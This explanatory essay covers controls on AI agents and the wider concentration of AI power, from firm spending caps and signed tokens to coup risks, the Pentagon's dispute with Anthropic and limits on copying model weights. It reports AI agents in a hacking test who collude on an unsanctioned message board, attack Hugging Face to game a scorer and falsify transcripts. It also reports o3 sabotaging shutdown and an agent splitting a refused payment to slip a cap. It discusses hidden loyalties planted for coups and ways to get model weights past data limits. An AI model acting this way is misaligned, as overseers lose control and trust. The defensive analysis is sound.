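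Even the undisputed refusal gave one private citizen a say over a military operation, and he does not seem to have broken any rule or contract. A contract guaranteeing coverage would have made a later refusal a breach, but a court could not have restored service in time for the attack. Only another way to communicate would have helped. Ukraine still had few alternatives in April 2025, when it had about 50,000 Starlink terminals, according to Reuters, and fewer than a thousand from the European operator Eutelsat.

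A backup works the same way whether the main service fails by accident or because its owner cuts it off. In July 2025 a software fault took Starlink down for about two and a half hours, including along the Ukrainian front, and a second network would have helped as much then as in a deliberate cutoff. A backup does not make accidents less likely, but it can deter a deliberate cutoff, because an owner gains much less by threatening one if the customer can switch to another service.

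Limits designed for accidents are often too loose for deliberate attacks. The British grid covers the loss of any single large unit because independent failures rarely coincide, but an attacker can cause several failures at once. In December 2015, hackers cut power at three Ukrainian distribution companies within about half an hour, and roughly 225,000 customers lost electricity. An attacker could also wait until a grid is least able to absorb a shock, as the Texas grid was at 2:47 a.m. on 12 March 2024.

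Limits designed for accidents may also group sites or suppliers in the wrong way to prevent misuse. ERCOT adds up the sites that one electrical fault could disconnect, whoever owns them. One company with data centres across Texas, or a hacker who controlled them, could switch off more than 3,200 MW without any local group exceeding the cap. To guard against this, ERCOT would also have to add up the sites that one person could control, as commodity exchanges do with accounts. Similarly, spreading their work across the four designated suppliers would protect British banks from a fault at one of them, but might not protect them from an order by the US government, because all four belong to American companies.

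## Spending limits, permissions and separate roles in AI-run firms

In a company run by AI agents, the buyers, sellers and accountants may all be copies of one model. A single hacker, faulty update or mistaken goal could then affect them all at once. But software can check every transaction an agent attempts, so the owners can apply limits that would be too tedious to apply to human staff.

Suppose two people own a coffee importer with $5 million of capital and leave its daily business to 40 AI agents. The agents buy beans, sell them to roasters, pay suppliers, trade coffee futures, and hire truckers and freelancers.

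### Five limits for one firm

| What the owners limit | Level | Breach it bounds | What it misses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Each payment | $50,000 | One false invoice | Many smaller payments |
| Total payments per day | $400,000 | A run of false invoices | Promises to pay later |
| Coffee futures | $2 million | A reckless bet | Bets through another firm |
| Credentials | One task, for one day | Theft of data or access | Agents that pool their access |
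| Changes to these limits | Both owners, after two days | Removal of the other limits | Owners who approve without checking |

The payment limit does little by itself, because an agent that paid a false $50,000 invoice every minute would pay out $3 million in an hour. The daily limit caps the loss at $400,000 a day, or $2 million if a fraud runs for five days before anyone notices. The owners can set this limit based on the loss the firm could survive. Any larger payment, such as one for a whole container of beans, needs an owner's approval.

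Futures need a separate limit on position size because a small deposit controls a large position. If the deposit is 10%, agents that spent $400,000 a day on deposits would hold $20 million of futures after five days. A 25% fall in the price would then cost $5 million, all of the firm's capital. With position size limited to $2 million, the same fall would cost $500,000.

An agent can get round a daily spending limit by signing a contract that commits the firm to later payments. If it signs a three-year warehouse lease at $30,000 a month, it spends only $30,000 on the first day but commits the firm to $1.08 million. The owners should count the whole commitment against the limit on the day the agent signs.

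Spending limits don't stop an agent from leaking a customer database it can access, so the owners should give each agent only the credentials that its current task requires. This also limits what a hacker can reach by taking over one agent. No agent should be able to delete the records that the owners would use to trace a theft, or to change the limits, since it could then raise its own payment limit.

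These controls all depend on enforcement from outside the agents. In the purchasing experiment by Okamoto and colleagues, the rule was only a sentence in a prompt, which a model could ignore. A bank can refuse any payment over $50,000 without the agent's cooperation.

### Keys and permissions

*How to Count AIs* (Arbel, Goldstein and Salib, 2026) proposes a legal form that would let outsiders check such permissions. Its "algorithmic corporation", or A-corp, is a company that people own and AI systems run. It can hold property, make contracts and be sued in its own name. The law would recognize an action as the company's only if it carried a digital signature that traces to the company's secret key. Whoever holds this owner key can do anything the company can do, and can also issue tokens, which are narrower permissions that expire or that the key holder can cancel.

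In their example, an AI agent improving a home internet connection makes 17 copies of itself. One copy's token lets it look at the network settings but not change them, and another's lets it make purchases of up to $100. A public registry could record such permissions, letting a seller's software check in a fraction of a second whether a token covers a purchase. Suppose the coffee importer's buying agent holds a token that lets it buy only beans, up to $50,000, until Friday. If it tries to order $60,000 of beans, the supplier sees the order fail.

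The company is responsible for everything its agents do with its key or tokens, so there is no need to decide whether 17 copies are one agent or 17. It cannot escape a debt by arguing that one copy exceeded its instructions. Investigators could trace a signature back through the chain of tokens to the company and its human owners.

The design is weakest at the top. Arbel and colleagues would have the owners give the owner key to an AI manager, which could then spend all the company's assets or lift any limit on its subordinates. Shamir's company president has the same freedom, because he holds enough pieces of the signing key to act alone. The importer's owners would do better to keep the key and give the manager a limited token, although they would then have to handle more requests.

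Arbel and colleagues do not expect enough companies to adopt the form voluntarily. A pedestrian hit by an AI-driven van never chose to deal with its operator, and a money launderer prefers a customer nobody can trace. Arbel and colleagues would eventually make registration compulsory for AI agents that act in public and require businesses to check the credentials of agents they deal with. A business that failed to check might share liability for harm the agent caused.

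### Limits that fall when conditions change

A limit that is safe in an ordinary month may be too loose after a bad harvest, as in the wheat example. In *Assurance-Conditioned Continuous Authorization for Autonomous AI Agents*, Shajari (2026) proposes limits that tighten automatically when the evidence behind them no longer applies.

The owners first declare a ceiling that the agent can never exceed. Software then works out how much authority below that ceiling the current evidence supports. A piece of evidence e counts at time t only if two conditions hold:

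Valid(e, t) and Applicable(e, X)

X describes the present state of the agent and its surroundings. A test of the trading agent in calm markets can be free of mistakes and still not apply after a frost destroys much of Brazil's crop.

Suppose the owners tested the agent only on days when coffee prices moved by less than 3%, and prices then start moving by 8% a day. The software might cut the futures limit from $2 million to $500,000 or require an owner to approve each trade, even though neither the rules nor the agent has changed. New tests in volatile markets could restore the limit, but only up to the original $2 million.

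An order can also wait in a queue while the limit it was approved under changes. Shajari's system therefore gives each change in authority a version number. If the agent gets approval under version 41 and the frost triggers version 42 before the order goes out, the system rejects the order and the agent has to apply again. Ronin's thieves got their fifth approval through a permission that nobody had cancelled, and this kind of check is meant to catch such outdated permissions.

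Shajari tested a prototype with a simulated broker. The prototype reduced and restored limits as intended, ignored irrelevant changes, and rejected outdated orders. These tests show that the software works as designed in one setting, but they don't measure how much money it would save in a real market. The system has to learn about the frost promptly, and the agent must not control the evidence, because it could then hide bad results to keep its limit. Shajari leaves for future work the harm that several agents can do together.

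Falling limits could also be dangerous if many firms used similar tests and the lower limits applied to positions they already held. The firms might all have to sell on the same day, as Archegos's banks did.

### Separating the rule-makers from the money

The owners could also arrange the work so that no agent both writes the spending rules and spends the money. In *AgentCity*, Ruan and Zhang (2026) design such a system for agents with many different owners. Agents propose and vote on rules, ordinary software carries them out, and people judge misconduct. The rules are smart contracts, programs that run automatically on a public blockchain. People can read these rules even if they can't follow the reasoning of the agents that produced them.

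The contracts come in three tiers. Agents cannot change the foundational contracts, which people write, or the middle tier, which sets out procedures. They write only the contracts for particular tasks, including budgets and deadlines, and software rejects any proposal that exceeds a budget cap, even if the agents have approved it. At the coffee importer, agents could vote to buy more Kenyan beans and fewer Colombian ones, but not to raise the $400,000 daily limit.

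Agents must also deposit a digital fingerprint of their work records before anyone evaluates the work. If they later rewrite the records, the fingerprint will no longer match. This does not detect records that were false from the start.

The importer can protect its money by requiring every payment to satisfy rules that the paying agent did not write. Dividing its agents into departments would not be enough by itself. If each department could pay bills alone, the division could increase losses, as it can with the officials in Persson, Roland and Tabellini's model.

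Ruan and Zhang have planned a test but have no results yet. They will run each of four arrangements, from no governance to the full system, ten times with 200 agents that share a pool of resources. Halfway through the 200 rounds, they will add ten free-riders and a bloc of five agents that vote together, remove 20 of the most trusted agents, and mark one completed project as a failure. A separate experiment will use up to 1,000 agents. So far they have run only small pilots with mock contracts, which showed that the experiment was feasible.

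Even a good result would leave the hardest attacks untested. All five members of the voting bloc will submit identical rankings, which makes them as easy to detect as possible, and Ruan and Zhang acknowledge that smaller or more careful groups may go undetected. The experiment uses fixed decision rules instead of human judges, so it cannot test whether real judges would be careless or corrupt. If the judges fail and most of the agents are hostile, the design has no further defence.

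### Seven hundred agents in one attack

A per-agent payment limit of $50,000 lets 40 agents pay out $2 million at once, so the daily limit has to apply to their combined payments, just as commodity exchanges apply limits to linked accounts together. Payments are easy to total because one bank can add them all up, but access and effort are much harder to total, as the July 2026 attack on Hugging Face showed.

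OpenAI had started tens of thousands of agents on a test of hacking skill and meant to keep them isolated from each other. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) found that about 1,200 of them exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files on an unsanctioned message board. The first message appeared on the evening of 8 July, and more than 50 agents had joined within a few hours. About 700 took part in the attack, which began on 11 July.

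Many of these agents had impossible tasks, which gave them a common interest in fooling the automatic scorer. METR, an independent evaluator of AI systems, concluded that they attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how the scorer worked. Together they achieved things none of them could have achieved alone. One agent did much of the coordination, and 9 of 30 randomly chosen agents had at some point received work that originated with it.

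The investigation covered only about a week, and it missed a small part of the activity. The investigators also relied heavily on AI agents, which they describe as often unreliable, to read some 1,300 very long transcripts. But they had a copy of the message board itself, so the overall scale they report is probably about right.

Limiting each agent separately would have left most of the danger in place, because a group of agents carried out the breach. The coffee importer's owners should therefore limit communication as well as spending. If buying agents can reach accounting agents only through standard purchase orders, the two groups will find it harder to agree on a false invoice. The owners should also treat all the agents that can reach each other as a single actor when they estimate the largest possible loss.

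An A-corp makes this counting easier within one company because every token traces back to the same key. But an agent could set up a second company with another $400,000 daily limit. Arbel and colleagues expect the cost of registering and funding new companies to discourage this. That cost would be small compared with a multimillion-dollar breach, so the registry would also need to link companies under common control.

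### Approvers that make the same mistakes

Agents can also fail together without exchanging messages. Suppose the importer requires a second AI agent to approve every payment over $10,000. If both agents run on the same model, a forged invoice that fools the buyer will probably fool the approver too. The owners could run one of the agents on another company's model, but this may help less than they expect.

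Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025) examined how hundreds of models answered multiple-choice questions in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*. In one set of 71 models, two models that both got a question wrong chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time on average, compared with 33% if they had chosen randomly among the wrong answers. In another set of 349 models, the figures were 42% and 13%. Models from the same company tended to agree more, but so did more accurate models, even when different companies had made them. The importer may therefore get less independence than it hoped for if it chooses the two best models on the market.

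The study also tested models as judges of other models' answers. The judges overrated models less accurate than themselves, because they accepted wrong answers that they would have given too, and underrated more accurate models. An AI approver may therefore miss the errors it is most likely to make itself and reject some good work by a better agent.

Hiring agents can make the same choices across many firms. Kim and colleagues simulated employers who each interview the top quarter of applicants for similar jobs. If 20 employers ranked applicants independently and at random, only about 0.3% of applicants would get no interviews. When each employer used a randomly chosen language model, about 20% got no interviews.

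Forecasts have a similar problem. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) compares forecasts by GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini, which come from three companies, on 568 questions with known answers. The correlations between their errors ranged from 0.74 to 0.82, where 1 would mean that the errors rose and fell in perfect step. Some of this correlation is unavoidable. If three forecasters all give a fair coin a 50% chance of heads, their errors will be identical whichever way it lands. But the importer should not assume that dividing its futures among three companies' models would make their bad bets cancel out.

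*The Subjectivity of Monoculture* (2026) cautions that whether models agree "too much" depends on what one would expect from independent models. Suppose two models judge every easy invoice correctly, but each has a 50% chance of misjudging a hard one, independently of the other. If half of the invoices are hard, each model is wrong on 25% of the total. Someone who knew only that error rate would expect both models to be wrong on 6.25% of invoices. The true figure is 12.5% because the same invoices are hard for both models, and the difference could be mistaken for a shared bias.

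The importer loses the same money either way, but the remedy depends on the cause. If the models have similar biases because they were trained in similar ways, a sufficiently different model might help. If some invoices are simply hard to judge, the firm needs better evidence, such as a phone call to the supplier or the warehouse's own record of the delivery. Ordinary software should do the arithmetic, because a program that stops payments at $400,000 does not make a language model's errors of judgement.

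These studies used older models than those available in late 2026. Kim and colleagues' result on accuracy suggests that newer models could be even more alike, but someone would have to measure this.

### What an AI agent has to lose

The importer's limits contain an agent whatever its aims. The threat of punishment can also deter it, but only if it has something to lose. Arbel and colleagues argue that nearly every goal takes money, permissions and computing power. An agent that expects a fine to drain its company's account therefore has a reason to obey the law, even if it feels no fear and does not care about its own survival. In the compliance condition, the A-corp's assets make F collectable, and its lasting identity gives it a reputation to lose, R. An escaped copy would struggle to replace either, since sellers of computing power would prefer a registered customer they could sue.

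This argument is stronger for an agent building a coffee business over many years than for one that only has to finish a task this afternoon, because the second agent loses nothing if a court empties the account next year. An agent may also steal resources instead of buying them.

Some evidence suggests that models act to keep running. Arbel and colleagues cite tests by Palisade Research in which OpenAI's o3 model sabotaged its shutdown mechanism in 79 of 100 trials. Models that already resisted shutdown did so more often when the prompt described them as the only copy. This is a mixed result for deterrence, because an agent that acts to keep running might obey the rules to avoid shutdown or might disable the shutdown mechanism.

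Some of the agents in the Hugging Face attack recruited volunteers to end their own runs in order to gather information for the group, according to *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Greenblatt, 2026), a summary of the inquiry Greenblatt took part in. The threat of shutdown would hardly deter such a volunteer. Arbel and colleagues anticipate this problem with an example of twins who are each content as long as one of them succeeds. Punishing only one twin deters neither, so the law would have to punish them together.

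An A-corp is supposed to create a single target for punishment. Its leading agents have reason to share power only with agents that have similar goals, since agents with different goals would waste the company's money. Companies that choose badly will eventually fail, which should leave mostly companies that act coherently and respond to fines. This seems plausible over the long run, but a badly organized company could do a lot of damage before it fails.

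Expecting to be checked did not make the Hugging Face attackers comply either. They wrongly believed the scorer would examine their transcripts for cheating, so they looked for ways to falsify them. METR found falsified entries in about 7% of the transcripts it examined, all on a small scale, and Greenblatt adds that the agents rarely seemed to be trying to deceive people. In effect, the agents responded to a higher p by trying to lower it. An owner who relies on audits has to keep the records where agents cannot change them.

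These agents also stood to gain a passing score, not money, so a spending limit would not have reduced their gain. The importer would face the same problem if it judged its buying agent by the savings the agent reported. The agent could then do best by falsifying delivery records, without making any improper payments. The owners could remove that gain by having the warehouse record deliveries independently.

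An agent might also behave well for years while it gathers enough resources to make punishment impossible. Arbel and colleagues reply that A-corps would keep its wealth where courts can see and seize it, and that a prosperous agent has less to gain from rebelling. They also suggest licences that tie a company's permitted size to its record of trustworthiness. These would stop an agent that misbehaved early, but a patient one would earn each increase. A ceiling that good behaviour cannot raise, like the one in Shajari's design, is safer against such an agent.

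### Limiting persistence

*Regulating the Agency of LLM-based Agents* (Boddy and Joseph, 2025) proposes limiting an agent's behavioural tendencies instead of its permissions. Boddy and Joseph would measure how consistently the agent holds to its preferences, how far it proceeds without asking people, and how persistently it pursues a goal when blocked. For example, if the bank refuses a $60,000 payment, a more persistent agent might try two payments of $30,000 instead of reporting the problem.

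To measure each tendency, Boddy and Joseph would train a probe, a simple statistical model that reads a property from a language model's internal activity. A controller would then adjust that activity until the reading reached a chosen level. Regulators could set different levels for different kinds of work, and an absolute ceiling for every agent. For example, an agent running critical infrastructure might have weak preferences and check with people often, but stay highly persistent so that it is reliable. Earlier researchers used this technique to change a chatbot's internal representation of its user's age and education, but Boddy and Joseph have not yet tested it on agency.

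The Hugging Face attack gives some reason to take persistence seriously. A model that OpenAI described as highly persistent was responsible for most of the activity, while another model, GPT-5.6 Sol, accounted for only about 5%. This is weak evidence, since the models may have differed in other ways and OpenAI may have run more copies of one than of the other. Limiting persistence would not change the possible gain from a breach, so the importer would still need its other limits.

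### Competing with a firm that has no limits

Consumer products still placed tight limits on agents in late 2026. OpenAI's *Introducing ChatGPT Wallet* (2026) describes a payment system for Dots, the company's personal agents, launched on 13 November. The agent never sees the user's card details, and every purchase requires a security check. *OpenAI rolls out ChatGPT Wallet to let Dots AI agents make purchases* (Steele, 2026) reports that the user reviews the items and the total, chooses a card, and approves the purchase with a check such as a fingerprint or face scan. At launch, only American Pro subscribers could use it. Some retailers and service providers have banned agents.

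Requiring the user to approve each payment keeps the agent from spending money unnoticed, as long as the user reads the screen and the screen is accurate. Bybit's signers also approved each transfer, but the description they saw was false.

It would be impractical for an owner of the coffee importer to check every purchase. If its agents made 2,000 payments a day and the owner spent 30 seconds on each, the checks would take nearly 17 hours. Business products can apply written rules automatically. Amazon's AgentCore Policy, which Shajari discusses, checks each request at a gateway between the agent and its tools. Consumer products may move in the same direction, since Steele reports that OpenAI's goal is to give agents more control over purchases.

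Tight limits lose a firm some deals because some sellers will not wait until morning for an owner's approval. Suppose the importer loses $250,000 a year this way. Without limits, it would have a 2% chance each year of a breach that costs the firm, its lenders and its customers $20 million in total. The limits reduce that loss to $2 million, so they save an average of $360,000 a year, which is more than they cost.

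The owners may still prefer to remove the limits. Arbel and colleagues favour limited liability for A-corps, under which owners normally lose only what they have invested, although courts could hold them liable for more in cases such as fraud or inadequate funding. With $5 million at stake, the owners expect to lose $100,000 a year without the limits and $40,000 with them. The limits save the owners only $60,000 and cost them $250,000, while most of the benefit goes to lenders and customers.

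A rival without limits would have about a 90% chance of going five years without a breach, and would by then have earned $1.25 million more than the importer. Arbel and colleagues acknowledge that withholding permissions is inefficient, since one agent can do far less than a thousand working in parallel, but they expect competition to eliminate companies that hand out permissions carelessly. It probably would if carelessness caused frequent losses. When disasters are rare and mostly hurt other people, however, competition can favour the careless company for years.

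Compulsory insurance would give the owners a better reason to keep the limits. An insurer covering the full loss could charge as little as $40,000 a year if the importer kept the limits, but would have to charge at least $400,000 if it didn't. Boddy and Joseph likewise suggest that insurers charge more for agents with greater agency. The insurer would need continuous access to the importer's controls, because an owner could otherwise show it a $50,000 payment limit in January and remove the limit in February.

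## Dividing control of AI in governments, militaries and AI companies

The coffee importer's owners can turn to the courts and the police if their agents steal from them. But if AI systems come to do most of the work of soldiers and police, whoever controls those systems could stage a coup and disable the people who would punish it. That would be a decisive breach, so preventing it would depend heavily on limiting what any one person or company can do with AI.

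### Seizing power without followers

A general who wants to overthrow a government needs soldiers to obey him, officials to keep ministries running and workers to keep the economy going. Any of them may refuse, and some may fight back, as presidential guards often do. *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025), by Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar for the research organization Forethought, argues that advanced AI could remove this limit on power.

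A leader could replace his subordinates with AI systems that obey only him. He could do this without revealing a plot, because a president is often the military's formal commander and has a respectable reason to insist that its robots follow his orders. In one of Forethought's scenarios, a military buys robot soldiers during a crisis and trains them to obey both the law and the head of state, without specifying which takes priority if they conflict.

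AI systems could also have hidden loyalties. The head of an AI company could tell the systems that do its research to make the next generation secretly loyal to him, and that generation could pass the loyalty on to its successors. An army might eventually buy robots that pass every test and still take his side in a coup. In 2025, developers could already train models to deceive users about their intentions, although Forethought considered this deception basic and easy to discover.

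A few people could also gain exclusive access to AI that is far better than anyone else's at hacking, designing weapons or planning. Forethought expects the number of leading developers to shrink as training costs rise, and AI that speeds up its own development could widen the leader's advantage. Inside a company, automation could leave only a few executives with access to the best models. Those executives might then hack an army's robots or secretly build their own.

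AI can also make conspiracy more profitable by replacing human accomplices. In the earlier example of joint approval, four insiders would not steal $30 million, because each expected to lose $10 million by taking part. If loyal AI systems replace three of them, the ringleader still expects to lose $10 million but keeps the whole $30 million, because the AI systems take no share. They also will not report him.

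Much of this argument rests on abilities that AI did not have when Forethought published it. Loyal workforces and hidden loyalties also become dangerous mainly after governments put AI in charge of weapons or important offices. But a plotter would not need a fully automated army, since coups have succeeded with only a few battalions when the plotters kept other forces from intervening.

### Which remedies are caps

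Forethought's proposals combine structural caps with ways of discovering a plot.

| Proposal | What it does | Type |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody may command enough military AI for a coup | Limits what one commander can do | Cap |
| Several independent developers supply military AI | Limits what one hidden loyalty can do | Cap |
| Several people must approve access to models without safeguards | Stops one insider from acting alone | Cap |
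| Several institutions get access to the strongest models | Reduces one group's lead over the rest | Cap on relative power |
| AI systems refuse to break the law or plant hidden loyalties | Takes away a plotter's workforce | Cap, if the refusals hold |
| Auditors search models for hidden loyalties | Makes discovery likelier | Monitoring |
| Developers log how people use AI and protect whistleblowers | Makes discovery likelier | Monitoring |
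| Contracts restrict how governments use AI | Lets a supplier object, sue or withdraw | Penalty, or a cap if software enforces the terms |

These proposals rely little on punishment, and monitoring has to work early. If auditors find a hidden loyalty in military robots before the army buys them, they can stop the sale, but finding it afterwards may be too late. Forethought would therefore give auditors access to a model's internals and training data, and ideally to the code that produced the model. Even with this access, auditing may fail if one developer is so far ahead that nobody else can understand its models.

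Training AI systems to refuse illegal orders would restore something like a soldier's ability to refuse. This is hard to do well, because a system that judges whether orders are legal may also reject a lawful one by mistake. Forethought says it isn't clear what such a system should do when branches of government disagree about what is legal. It tentatively suggests a simpler limit that would bar autonomous weapons from ever firing on a country's own citizens at home. Human soldiers would then have to deal with any insurrection, and they could refuse.

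A powerful leader might remove these limits before attempting a coup. Forethought replies that other powerful people would resist some of the changes, and that many leaders would consider seizing power only if an easy opportunity appeared. This is plausible for an opportunist, but less reassuring about a popular president who spends years weakening the checks on him, as several Latin American presidents did.

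### A capital guarded by three suppliers

Suppose 3,000 autonomous drones and ground robots guard a capital, 1,000 from each of three suppliers. For simplicity, assume a plot succeeds if it controls more than half of them.

Suppose an army has 3,000 robots, 1,000 of them from one supplier. If the head of that supplier has planted a hidden loyalty in his robots and uses them to attempt a coup, they will face 2,000 that remain loyal to the government. The disloyal robots could kill many people, but the coup should fail. The army would lose this protection if it stationed all of that supplier's robots in the capital and the others at the border. A limit on each supplier's share therefore has to apply in every important place as well as across the whole army.

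Using more suppliers makes a small betrayal more likely but a large one less likely. If each supplier independently has a 1% chance of being disloyal, the chance that at least one of three is disloyal is about 3%, compared with 1% for a single supplier. The chance that at least two are disloyal is about 0.03%, and those two might be loyal to different people.

None of this protects the government from a commander with authority over all 3,000 robots. He doesn't need the robots to be secretly loyal to him, because they are designed to obey him. Forethought suggests limiting his power by putting different officers in charge of different groups of robots, or by requiring several officers to approve any large operation, perhaps with a court able to veto unlawful orders.

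Even three suppliers and three commanders may not be enough if a supplier and a commander conspire. If each commander controls one supplier's robots, a disloyal supplier and the commander of another supplier's robots together control 2,000 of the 3,000 robots. If each commander instead has an equal mix from all three suppliers, the two plotters' shares overlap and they control about 1,667, which is still more than half. With four suppliers, four commanders and equal mixes, one supplier and one commander would control about 44%.

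Shared components would undo most of this division. If all three suppliers design their robots with the same developer's AI, that AI could plant one hidden loyalty in all 3,000 robots. Forethought therefore wants several suppliers that use AI from several developers. A hacker could similarly compromise all the robots through a shared update server. Even models from different developers tend to make some of the same mistakes.

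Forethought also recommends a remote off-switch that works independently of the robots' AI. The switch could stop a disloyal group, but an officer who held the switch for every robot could also turn off the ones defending the government. The army would need a separate switch for each supplier's robots, with a different person holding each one.

### Several models at the Pentagon

The Pentagon has begun using several AI suppliers, mainly to keep up with the best technology. *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October* (Vincent, 2026) quotes Emil Michael, the Pentagon's technology chief, as saying the department had made a mistake by being "solely reliant on one model". He worried that a single supplier might fall behind its rivals.

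At the end of August 2026, xAI's Grok and OpenAI's ChatGPT joined Google's Gemini on the Pentagon's AI portal (Vincent, 2026, *Grok and ChatGPT join Gemini in Pentagon's enterprise genAI portal*). Offering three models does not limit any one model's share of use, since everybody could choose the same one. In another of Forethought's scenarios, a military has several AI advisers, but most officers use the most capable. Plotters hack that adviser and have it tell everyone at once that a coup has already succeeded.

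### The Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic

Anthropic's Claude was the first advanced AI model on the Pentagon's classified networks, according to *The Pentagon Has a Big Tech Problem* (Toh and Mullins, 2026). Anthropic relaxed its usual terms for national security work but kept two prohibitions, on lethal autonomous warfare and on mass surveillance of Americans. In January 2026 Pete Hegseth, who heads the Pentagon, ordered the department to put "any lawful use" into its AI contracts.

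According to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026), Hegseth then gave Anthropic until 27 February to accept the new term, and it refused. In early March he declared Claude a supply-chain risk, which lets the Pentagon exclude it from its own systems and from its contractors' work for it. His department ordered Anthropic's products removed within 180 days.

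The government's main argument is that the president and Congress answer to voters for how the country fights, while a company does not. The America First Policy Institute, a think tank that supports President Trump's agenda, says a supplier cannot embed itself in military systems while keeping "a private veto over lawful operations". Elon Musk's refusal to provide Starlink coverage near Crimea shows why a government might worry about such a veto.

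An Anthropic executive asked about a contractor's use of Claude in a sensitive operation abroad, which media reports identified as the capture of Venezuela's president, Nicolás Maduro, in January. Michael also wrote that the episode raised doubts about whether Anthropic might make its software stop working. Anthropic suggested that this was a misunderstanding and said it had no remote "kill switch".

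Anthropic said in February that current models were too unreliable for fully autonomous weapons and that domestic mass surveillance was incompatible with democratic values. It had stated its conditions openly, so the Pentagon could have bought from another company. The supply-chain label went further by making other contractors drop Claude too. According to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*, Anthropic told the court it could lose hundreds of millions or even billions of dollars in contracts.

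On 25 September 2026 the federal appeals court in Washington upheld the label by two votes to one. The majority accepted that Anthropic meant well, but held that the law covers anyone who might manipulate a product to deny its function, whatever the motive. It reasoned that the lack of a kill switch did not settle the matter, because Anthropic shapes Claude's behaviour each time it trains a new version, and the Pentagon cannot use old versions forever.

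That reasoning applies to nearly every AI supplier. OpenAI, Google and xAI also train new versions, and agreeing to all lawful uses does not stop them from changing how those versions behave. One of the judges in the majority called the technology "a fundamental black box" at the hearing in May, according to Bloomberg Government's *Appeals Court Skeptical Anthropic Can Block US Supply-Risk Label*. To limit what any supplier can do, the Pentagon would have to test each new version, keep a working copy of the old one and have another supplier ready.

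Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson dissented. She read the law as covering deliberate subversion and deception, and did not think it applied to a company that openly enforces restrictions the government dislikes. She warned that Anthropic's replacement would have to accept the Pentagon's demands or risk the same label. In August a court in California had set aside a separate label issued under a narrower law, and the appeals court said it did not dispute that conclusion.

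On 13 October, Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label* (2026) quotes Anthropic's argument that the ruling gives Hegseth "virtually unchecked power" over contractors. The court had not decided by 20 November, when Morse predicted in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?* (2026) that it would agree to a rehearing. He cites three major cases since 2018 in which the court reversed rulings that favored the executive branch, which is suggestive but a small sample.

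### Who gains from having several suppliers

The dispute complicates Forethought's hope that contracts can restrain a government. Forethought points out that a government cannot change a supplier's terms on its own. Anthropic never agreed to the change, but the Pentagon could still punish it and make deals with its competitors. Biddle (2026), in *The Pentagon Asked OpenAI for Artificial Intelligence Designed to Rarely Say No*, found that the Pentagon had sought a tool with "minimal refusal rates". A model that rarely refuses is useful to a commander planning a coup as well as to an honest one with urgent work.

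Having several suppliers protects a government from any one company, but also lets it choose the company that imposes the fewest conditions. Suppliers could check the government only if enough of them kept the same limits. The supply-chain label makes this less likely because a company that refuses to drop its limits loses business with many contractors instead of just one contract.

Congress could write the most important limits on military AI into law. A president might still ignore them but could not escape them by changing suppliers. Legislation would also answer the objection that a company has no mandate to set military policy.

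The dispute also shows how long a military can depend on one supplier. The Pentagon wanted Anthropic to keep providing Claude for up to six months, even while barring contractors from using it. Michael said on 10 September that about 90% of the classified work had moved to other models and the rest would follow by the end of the month. Toh and Mullins wrote in late October that it was still unclear whether the Pentagon had found an adequate replacement. They cite reports of difficulty from March, but Michael had good reason to present the move as a success.

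### Limits on copying model weights

A trained model consists mostly of its weights, which are files of numbers that determine how it responds. Anyone who copies them and has enough computing power can run the model without its developer's permission or monitoring, and can try to train away its safeguards. The developer can't take the copy back, and probably can't punish the thief if he works for a foreign government.

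One protection is to require several people to approve access to the model's weights, as with missile launches. Forethought adds that the rule must also cover senior executives, who might otherwise demand an exception. Most employees don't need the weights, because they can use the model through an interface that records what they ask.

A developer can also limit how much data leaves the computers that hold the weights. A large model might take up 1 terabyte, or 1,000 gigabytes. Over a connection that carries 10 gigabits a second, a thief could copy it in about 13 minutes. If the computers could send out only 10 gigabytes a day, copying the model would take 100 days.

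This delay gives the developer time to notice. If its security staff have a 5% chance of spotting the theft on any day, the thief has about a 0.6% chance of completing a 100-day theft undetected. But he might shrink the file to a quarter of its size by storing each number less precisely, at some loss of quality. He would then need only 25 days and have about a 28% chance of success. If the limit applied separately to each of 50 computers, he could copy the full file in two days, with about a 90% chance of success. The developer therefore has to apply the limit to the total across all its computers, as the importer does with its agents' payments.

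A limit of 10 gigabytes a day would be practical for research computers but not for a popular chatbot. A service that writes 10 billion words a day sends out about 60 gigabytes of text, and the computers that produce the text need the model's weights. The developer has to let this traffic through while checking that nobody has hidden pieces of the weights in it. Network limits also don't stop someone from carrying away a disk.

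In 2024 OpenAI said that several people had to approve access to the storage holding its research models' weights, and that its research systems could connect only to approved internet addresses. In May 2025 Anthropic said that two people had to authorize access to weights and that it had begun limiting how fast data could leave its systems. Neither company said how much data could get out. Anthropic's security standard at the time did not aim to stop sophisticated insiders, the people Forethought worries about most.

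To protect the weights from tampering, Forethought suggests taking a digital fingerprint of a model straight after training and keeping it in several places, so that anyone can later check whether the files have changed. It also suggests having several people review the code and putting different teams in charge of different stages of training. However, a strict ban on changes would stop legitimate research, because researchers constantly modify models.

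An executive who can use the most powerful model does not need to steal it. Tight security may even increase his power by ensuring that nobody else has a copy, so limits on exclusive access must accompany limits on copying.

### One developer or several

Spreading advanced AI among several developers means they can check each other. If one developer's systems have a hidden loyalty, a rival's systems may detect it or help resist a coup. Competition also gives developers a commercial reason to sell access to their best models, which a monopoly can keep for itself. Forethought thinks a single national project would be especially risky, because the government and military would depend on it for all their AI and nobody outside it could inspect its work properly.

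But more developers mean more places from which model weights can be stolen. If each of five developers independently has a 2% chance of losing its weights in a given year, the chance that at least one does is nearly 10%. A single project could spend more on security, which might reduce its own risk to 1%. Developers may also rush safety tests for fear that a rival will release first. Forethought accepts that centralizing development could reduce both dangers, although it would not end a race between countries.

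A coup becomes easier when the leading developer is far ahead of everyone else, while the risk of theft and misuse depends more on the least careful developer. Increasing the number of developers from one to three or four could therefore make a coup much harder. A further increase to forty would probably add less protection against coups and considerably more risk of theft, because some of the extra developers would have weak security.

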